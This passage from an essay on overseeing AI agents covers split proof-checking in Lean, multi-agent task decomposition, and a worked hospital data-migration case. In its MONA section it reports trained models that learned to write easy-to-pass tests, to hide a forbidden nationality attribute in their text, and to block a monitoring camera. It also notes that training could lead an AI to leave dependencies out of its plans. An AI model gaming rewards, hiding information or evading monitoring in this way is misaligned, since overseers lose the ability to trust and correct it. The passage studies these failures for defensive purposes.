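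The pieces of a proof can depend heavily on each other and still be checked locally. In *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, the science journalist 韩 (2026) describes FormaTheoria, a system that a team based mainly at Tsinghua University used to formalise four theorems about finite groups. The network behind the last theorem has 30,298 statements and definitions with 186,187 links between them, about six for each. Lean can check each item separately because an item depends only on the statements and definitions of other items.

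The links do limit how many agents can work at once. The longest chain in that network has 458 layers. If every item took equally long and each layer had to wait for the one before, even an unlimited number of agents could work only about 66 times as fast as one. FormaTheoria ran independent tasks in parallel but made changes one at a time when they might affect the whole project. This was 4.2 times as fast as doing everything in sequence.

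### A thousand agents and one computer

The Anthropic team later repeated the Fermat proof with 1,000 agents and more general tools. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how one agent led and the other 999 helped. The agents claimed tasks and shared notes through an ordinary database instead of Prove2Me. They finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as the first team, and wrote a proof one-seventh as long.

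This was an easier job than the first one. The agents started with 47 lemmas that the earlier team had already proved and a list of 60 statements to prove, including the final theorem. They also ran on a newer model. The result is evidence that a large team can carry out a good plan without a special platform, but it is only weak evidence about whether the team could have found the plan.

In earlier trials, the agents had interfered with each other even though their lemmas were separate. When about 100 of them shared one machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Martin and colleagues solved this by giving each agent its own virtual machine.

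### What exact checking found in a human proof

In mathematics, a group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification theorem is the result that every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups.

The original proof was also divided. About 100 mathematicians wrote it over several decades, in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. The articles were connected by definitions and theorems written in ordinary mathematical prose, and referees checked each article separately.

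In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of code. According to Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, the agents started from a blueprint with 108 milestones. A Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), says that the work was split further into about 380 small tasks.

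Most of the errors found were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses. But the agents also had to depart from the published proof in 34 places that mattered more. The most serious case involved the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a result the classification relies on. As 虎嗅网 explains, John Walter's 1986 proof of it uses a claim that is false for the group PSL₂(49). The Axiom team worked with two experts on the classification, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and proved a new theorem to repair the argument.

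The classification is therefore still true, although nobody noticed for 40 years that one published step towards it was false. A missing hypothesis matters especially when splitting an evaluation, because each article can look correct to a referee who silently assumes the condition, while an author elsewhere applies the result to a case where the condition fails. FormaTheoria also had to resolve a conflict between the definitions in two classic texts. Someone who read only one of the texts would have had no reason to object to its definition.

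### What still needs judging as a whole

The kernel can establish that a proof is valid, but someone still has to decide whether the theorem means what people think it means. Leaving out the details, the formal statement of the classification in van Doorn (2019), in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, has this form:

if *G* is finite and simple, then *G* is cyclic of prime order, or alternating, or of Lie type, or sporadic.

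If the definition of "simple" accidentally contained an impossible condition, no group would satisfy it, and the theorem would be true but useless. If the definition of "Lie type" accidentally included every group, the theorem would be equally useless, because its conclusion would hold for any group. The kernel would accept a correct proof of either version, including every lemma.

To rule this out, people only need to read the final statement and every definition it depends on, and to know which axioms the proof uses. A strange definition that appears only in the middle of the proof might make the proof harder to reuse, but it can't make the final theorem false.

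For Fermat's Last Theorem, people have little left to read because the statement is one line that uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. The researchers wrote that line themselves, and a program confirmed that it matched the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard reports in a post on his blog, Xena's *FLT* (2026), that he compiled the code and repeated this comparison.

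Buzzard also points out that the new argument works only for prime exponents of 17 or more. The proof for the smaller odd primes comes from earlier formal work by other researchers, which covers every prime below 37. Reviewers of two separate proofs might easily have overlooked a gap between them, but Lean would not have accepted the theorem for all exponents if any case had been missing.

The classification takes more judgement because its statement depends on many complicated definitions. Van Doorn defined most of the sporadic groups by listing generators and the equations they satisfy. One wrong equation could define a different group. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026), a separate project, can help catch such mistakes. It constructs eight of the infinite families and 15 of the sporadic groups, and proves how many elements they have and that they are simple.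 For example, if a definition in the classification is meant to describe a group with 7,920 elements, a proof that the defined group has a different number of elements would expose the error.

An overseer of the hospital's plan would have a harder time with the final statement. "Every record survives the move" is less precise than it sounds, because "survives" could mean only that the text is intact, or also that the link to the patient's scans still works. The reviewers could all prove that their parts preserve the text without checking the links the doctors needed.

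### When splitting a task makes the work worse

Most teams of AI agents communicate in ordinary language and have no kernel to reject a misunderstanding. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but have more trouble as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

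In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) represent an agent's work as a graph of steps. A step depends on an earlier one, and is linked to it, if removing the earlier one from the agent's record would noticeably reduce the expected quality of the later step. A link is a *bridge* if removing it would split the graph in two. They argue that a bridge is a good place to hand work to another agent, because only one earlier step has to be passed on.

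A split can save a lot of reading. Agents normally reread their whole record before every step, so an agent that takes 100 steps rereads 0 + 1 + … + 99 = 4,950 earlier steps in total. Suppose two agents take 50 steps each. They reread 1,225 steps each, and if the second agent needs one result from the first throughout its work, that adds 50. The total is

1,225 + 1,225 + 50 = 2,500,

about half as much. With ten results instead of one, the total is 2,950. If the second agent needs all 50 of the first agent's steps from the start, the total is 4,950 again and the split has saved nothing.

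Yuan and colleagues prove that cutting at a bridge never increases this cost if the whole graph is known in advance. In practice an agent has to guess where the bridges will be, so their method, SAIGE, starts a new agent only where it predicts a bridge and lets agents look up earlier results as needed. They compared it with a single agent and three earlier methods for running teams. The scores below are for the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and higher is better.

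| Type of task | One agent | Three earlier team methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line work | 76.7 | 67.5 to 71.5 | 75.5 |
| Writing a complete software project | 48.7 | 41.0 to 47.4 | 49.2 |
| Research reports | 51.5 | 48.4 to 54.4 | 55.2 |
| Everyday tasks | 53.6 | 52.7 to 65.9 | 71.8 |

All three earlier methods did worse than a single agent on both kinds of programming work. Yuan and colleagues later examined the records and found fewer bridges in the programming tasks than in the others. Results were similar for a second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, except that a single agent also did slightly better than SAIGE on complete software projects.

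SAIGE's advantage required more output. On research reports, it wrote about 20 million tokens, compared with 7 million for a single agent, although it read about 2% fewer. On everyday tasks, its score rose from 62.5 with at most two agents to 71.8 with at most four, then fell to 64.0 with six. These tasks had an average of 2.82 bridges, which divide the work into about four parts. Allowing agents to start agents of their own also lowered the score.

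Splitting the work where there was no bridge seemed to do more harm than missing a real bridge, possibly because an agent could be left waiting for information that no other agent would send. The evidence is a correlation between scores and the accuracy of the predicted bridges, so task difficulty might explain some of it.

The definition of dependence misses cases where two steps contain the same information, and this gap would matter more for oversight. Suppose two earlier steps both contain the location of the hospital's only good backup. Removing either one makes no difference, because the agent can still read the other, so the graph shows no link to either. Someone who used the graph to decide what to pass on could leave out both. Finding this dependence requires removing both steps together, just as finding an interaction among three backup systems requires changing more than two at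 once.

The scores also measure how well the agents did the work, not how well someone else could judge it in parts. Splitting research reports among agents improved them, but a reviewer who sees only one section can't tell whether it contradicts another or relies on the same bad source.

### Rewards earned across several steps

Training can link steps that the task itself does not link. An agent in training usually gets credit for everything that follows from an action, so it can learn to take an early step that makes a later reward easier to get. If each step looks reasonable to the person who reviews it, the reviewers may not notice what the agent has learned.

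Suppose the hospital trains an agent to write a test for copied records and then copy the records. A reviewer scores the test, and the agent earns another point if its copy passes the test.

| | Reviewer's score for the test | Chance that the copy passes | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough test | 0.9 | 50% | 1.4 |
| Easy test | 0.7 | 100% | 1.7 |

The reviewer correctly rates the thorough test above the easy one, but in training the agent learns to write the easy one because passing it earns more reward than the reviewer's approval does.

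Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, proposed a remedy in *MONA*, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary training gives the action at step *t* credit for the reward at that step and all later ones:

*r*ₜ + *r*ₜ₊₁ + *r*ₜ₊₂ + …

MONA replaces the later rewards with *A*ₜ, the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be:

*r*ₜ + *A*ₜ

In the example, the agent would get 0.9 for the thorough test and 0.7 for the easy one, so it would learn to write the thorough test. It would still get a point for a copy that passes, but that point would affect only how it learns to copy. This works even if the reviewer doesn't recognise the trick, as long as the reviewer doesn't prefer the action that sets it up.

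Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three small settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a solution, and ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass. In the second, a model that processed loan applications could get more reward by passing on the applicant's nationality, which it was not supposed to use, and it learned to hide the nationality in its text. In the third, an agent in a simple grid was meant to push one box into a hole, but it learned to block the camera watching it so that it could push in more. MONA prevented all three behaviours. The agents earned less of the reward that ordinary training maximises, but they did better at what the researchers wanted.

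Two of these settings had only two steps, and the third was a toy world, so they are weak evidence about agents that work for days. MONA also doesn't stop an agent from fooling the reviewer within a single step. The reviewer also has to score steps by forecasting their value, not by copying past results. If the hospital's reviewer started giving higher scores to whatever kind of test had led to more passes, the easy test would soon be favored again.

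The main drawback is that the agent can learn only preparations whose value the overseer can foresee. Suppose an agent discovered that copying the records in an unusual order would make errors much easier to find later. Ordinary training could reward the agent for the eventual result. Under MONA, a reviewer who saw no point in the unusual order would give it a low score, and the agent would learn to stop using it.

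## Testing whether a given plan can be split: a worked case

The hospital's plan has only six parts, so we can work out by hand which need to be judged together. To keep the example simple, we assume the hospital has enough engineers and disk space, the copy finishes before the restart begins, and staff can read but not edit records during the move.

### Drawing the map

The overseer starts with the three requirements for the whole plan: the hospital can always recover every patient record, the service is down for at most 60 minutes in total, and the staff guide describes the new system correctly. The overseer then lists what each part reads, changes and uses up, and which requirements it can affect.

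| Part | Reads | Changes | Uses up | Can affect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the records | Old store | New store | – | Recovery |
| Shorten backup retention | – | How long backups last | – | Recovery |
| Delete the old store | – | Old store | – | Recovery |
| Restart the database | – | Running database | Outage minutes | Outage |
| Switch the logins | Staff accounts | Login system | Outage minutes | Outage |
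| Rewrite the guide | Design of the new system | Guide | – | Guide |

The overseer links two parts if one changes something that the other reads or changes, or if both can affect the same requirement. Two parts that only read the same thing don't need a link.

The last column is necessary because some links don't involve shared data. Wong, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Eureka*, describe a system of AI agents that divides up long research tasks. They prove that two jobs give the same result in either order if neither changes anything that the other reads or changes. Shortening the retention period passes this test when paired with copying or deletion, because neither of those jobs reads or changes the backups. But the three jobs together can still lose the records, whatever order they run in, so the overseer has to link them through the recovery requirement.

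The map therefore has three groups. The first contains copying, retention and deletion, and the second contains the restart and the login switch. The guide is in a group by itself because the design it describes is already fixed.

Suppose each part can be in one of four states: not started, under way, finished correctly, or finished with a fault that nobody has noticed. The whole plan then has 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations of states, while the groups have

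4³ + 4² + 4 = 64 + 16 + 4 = 84.

If the map is right, each requirement depends on only one group, so the plan is safe whenever every group is safe. Judging the six parts one at a time would take only 24 judgements but would miss every case in which parts combine to cause harm.

### How the separate checks fail

Suppose the hospital backs up the old store every night and keeps each backup for 30 days, and the plan shortens that to 7 days. The copying job has a fault that drops some patients' allergies. As before, all three reviewers approve, because each assumes that the hospital can fall back on the other two sets of records.

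The agent copies the records and deletes the old store on day 1. The last backup of the old store expires on day 8. On day 10 a doctor opens a record and finds no allergies listed, and the hospital can no longer recover the missing data.

The hospital could have coped with any two of these three events. Under the old retention period, the last backup would have been kept until day 31. If the old store still existed, staff could have looked there. If the copy had been correct, they would have needed neither the backup nor the old store. As with the data centre's three backup systems, an overseer who tested the parts only in pairs would miss the problem.

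Robots can fail in a similar way. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot safety, describes robots that look competent at every step while hidden risk builds up. It counts an irreversible loss of the ability to recover as a safety failure, even if nothing has been damaged yet. A reviewer using that definition would question the shorter retention period without knowing about the plan's other parts, but would also question many harmless clean-up jobs.

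The second failure can occur without any fault. The restart takes the service down for 35 minutes and the login switch for 30. Each part has a limit of 40 minutes, so both pass. But the login switch needs a running database, so the two outages can't overlap, and together they last 65 minutes, which exceeds the plan's limit of 60. The separate limits allow a total of 80 minutes, so meeting both doesn't show that the whole plan meets its limit.

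### Four repairs and what they cost

The overseer can merge linked parts into groups and give each group to one reviewer. The reviewer of the first group has 64 combinations to consider. The records are at risk in 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 of these, if we count the copy as unreliable until it has finished correctly and the other two parts as dangerous once they begin.

Merging also deals with reviewers who rely on each other. The copying seemed safe because of the old store, and deleting the old store seemed safe because of the copy. Wong and colleagues treat circularly dependent parts as one part and require a joint check, because unverified claims can't establish each other. The drawback is that one reviewer, or a team working closely together, must understand copying, backups and deletion. Each part added to a group multiplies the number of combinations by four, so a large enough group would be as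 hard to judge as the original plan.

For the outage, the overseer can divide the 60 minutes in advance, giving 35 to the restart and 25 to the login switch. Each reviewer can then work alone, because two parts that stay within their shares can't exceed the total. With these shares, the restart passes and the login switch goes back for revision. Its engineers might, for example, create the new accounts beforehand so that the switch itself takes only 22 minutes.

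However, fixed shares rule out some acceptable plans. A 28-minute restart and a 30-minute login switch would fit within the hour, but the switch would fail its 25-minute limit. The overseer could avoid this by waiting for the restart to finish and giving the switch whatever time remains, but then nobody could finish reviewing the switch in advance. The estimates may also be wrong. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) predicts that agents will often overrun their budgets, because precise estimates are hard in complex environments. If the restart took 40 minutes, the hospital would break the one-hour limit even with a 25-minute switch. Keeping some minutes in reserve would help, but it would make the shares even smaller.

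A third repair is to put the steps in order. The agent copies the records, someone restores them from the new store and compares them with the originals, and the agent may delete the old store only if they match. This condition alone prevents the loss on day 10. Delaying the shorter retention period until the copy passes the same test would also protect the hospital if the old store broke down in the meantime.

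The hospital then has to pay for both stores until the test is over, and a quick test may not be enough. If one record in 10,000 is faulty, restoring 1,000 records at random has less than a 10% chance of finding a fault, so the hospital should compare every record. Tomašev and colleagues recommend allowing automatic reassignment after a failure in a reversible task, but stopping the work or referring it to a person after a failure in a critical, irreversible one. If the hospital's test fails, the agent should therefore not look for another way to complete the deletion.

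Conditions like this can fail if two jobs check them at the same moment. In a hospital version of Wong and colleagues' two-variable example, one job deletes the old store if the backups exist, and another deletes the backups if the old store exists. If the jobs run one after the other, the second job's condition is false, so it stops, but if both check before either acts, both deletions go ahead. To prevent this, the hospital would have to run such jobs one at a time, which would slow the move.

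When nobody knows how one part affects another, the overseer can try to set upper and lower bounds on the effect, as Go programs do with ko. Suppose the login switch takes 15 minutes if the restart leaves the staff accounts in memory, and 30 if it clears them. With a 35-minute restart, the total is between 50 and 65 minutes, so someone has to find out which case applies. If the engineers can shorten the restart to 28 minutes, the total is between 43 and 58, and it no longer matters which case applies.

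This requires two judgements instead of one, and the answer may still be inconclusive. The worst case may also lie between the two extremes. For the copy, the obvious extremes are a perfect copy and no copy. A perfect copy loses nothing, and if there were no copy, staff would notice immediately and stop the deletion. But gaps in an almost complete copy can go unnoticed until the backups have expired, so the overseer could find both extremes safe and still lose records.

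### Who draws the map

The AI system that wrote the plan may know its details best, so an overseer might ask it to draw the map too. The map still needs its own check, because all the later checks depend on it. With three requirements and six parts, the last column of the table contains 18 judgments about whether a part can affect a requirement. Six are "yes" and twelve are "no". The reviewers of the groups work from the "yes" judgments, so nobody will examine the "no" judgments unless the overseer assigns someone.

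One wrong "no" can overturn the verdict on the whole plan, however carefully the reviewers judge their groups, just as a wrong combination rule can in a debate. Training an AI system to get its plans approved could also encourage it to leave links out, because parts without links face fewer objections.

Suppose the plan doesn't stop staff from editing records. Staff keep using the old system until their logins switch, so an allergy that a nurse enters after the copy exists only in the old store. If the agent deletes that store before the next nightly backup, the entry is lost, even though the copy was perfect when someone tested it. The login switch can therefore affect recovery, so the two larger groups become one, and the number of combinations rises from 84 to 4⁵ + 4 = 1,028. Blocking edits would separate the groups again, but staff would have to keep notes on paper until the move was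 over.

The list of requirements can be incomplete too. Suppose the old login system hides psychiatric notes from most staff. The agent copies the notes correctly and gives everyone a working login to the new system, where anyone can read them. The overseer would miss this even if every entry in the table were right, because confidentiality isn't among the requirements.

Wong and colleagues recommend recording too many dependencies rather than too few. An unnecessary link adds work, but a missing one invalidates the guarantee. The overseer could therefore ask another person or AI system to draw a second map without seeing the first, then keep every link that appears on either. This works less well if both mapmakers tend to overlook the same links, as two copies of one model might.

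Access controls can enforce some of the map. Tomašev and colleagues would give each agent only the permissions its subtask needs, such as read-only access to particular rows of a table. If the agent switching the logins has no access to either store, an attempt to use one fails with an error instead of creating an unnoticed link. But permissions can't enforce a 60-minute total, and they wouldn't reveal that the nurse's entry was missing from the copy.

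### Three published rules for splitting

Tomašev and colleagues propose a rule for when AI agent systems should split a task, which they call "contract-first decomposition". A task may be handed over only if there is a precise way to verify its result. If the result is too subjective, expensive or complicated to verify, the system keeps splitting the task until each piece can be verified with an available method, such as a formal proof or an automated test.

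This would help with the hospital's records, because someone would have to specify an exact test for the copy before the work began. It wouldn't help with the outage. "The restart takes at most 40 minutes" and "the login switch takes at most 40 minutes" are both true and easy to verify, and splitting the jobs further would only create more limits to add up. Tomašev and colleagues recognise a related problem, in which malicious users divide a harmful project into harmless-looking tasks and the harm appears only when someone combines the results. Contract-first decomposition is a proposal within a larger design for markets in which agents hire one another.

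The rule in Aksu's Maestro Order is closer to what the hospital needs. The planner splits a task only if it is confident that the pieces are independent or cleanly ordered, and that each can be checked. Otherwise the system solves the task as a whole and checks the result. When a task is split, the system also checks the step that puts the pieces back together. Under this rule, a planner that identified the links would reject the six separate reviews and could accept the three groups. But the rule relies on the planner's confidence, so a planner that missed a link would split the task anyway. Aksu's simulations don't test whether a planner can recognise a clean split.

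Wong and colleagues go further and prove a theorem about splitting, which assumes that two kinds of check exist. The first is a check on each of the smallest parts, which must never accept a wrong result. The second is a *merge check* wherever parts are combined, which must be strict enough that if all the parts are correct and the merge check passes, the whole is correct. They call the merge check the central condition for splitting a task, and one of the easiest to omit when building a real system.

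A merge check could verify that a complete, tested copy of the hospital's records still exists, but if it ran only after all three parts had finished, it would detect the loss too late. Wong and colleagues therefore exclude any irreversible action that an agent takes before the checks have passed from their guarantee for parallel work.

They tested the system more than they tested this assumption. In one experiment, Eureka completed all 170 tasks and never accepted a result without a certificate from its checks. That is evidence that the software follows its procedure, but not that the merge checks are strict enough. Another experiment used 30,000 pairs of results that looked alike but differed in a crucial logical property. A method that merged results by similarity wrongly treated every pair as equivalent, while one that required an exact match or a certificate made no such mistakes. The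 researchers chose the pairs to be misleading, so merging by similarity would probably do better on ordinary work. Still, the hospital shouldn't accept the new store just because a summary of it resembles a summary of the old one.

In another 16,000 tests, agents worked at the same time, and the final result always matched what they would have produced by working one after another in some order. This rules out accidents like the two simultaneous deletions, but not the loss on day 10, when the agent carried out the hospital's steps one at a time.
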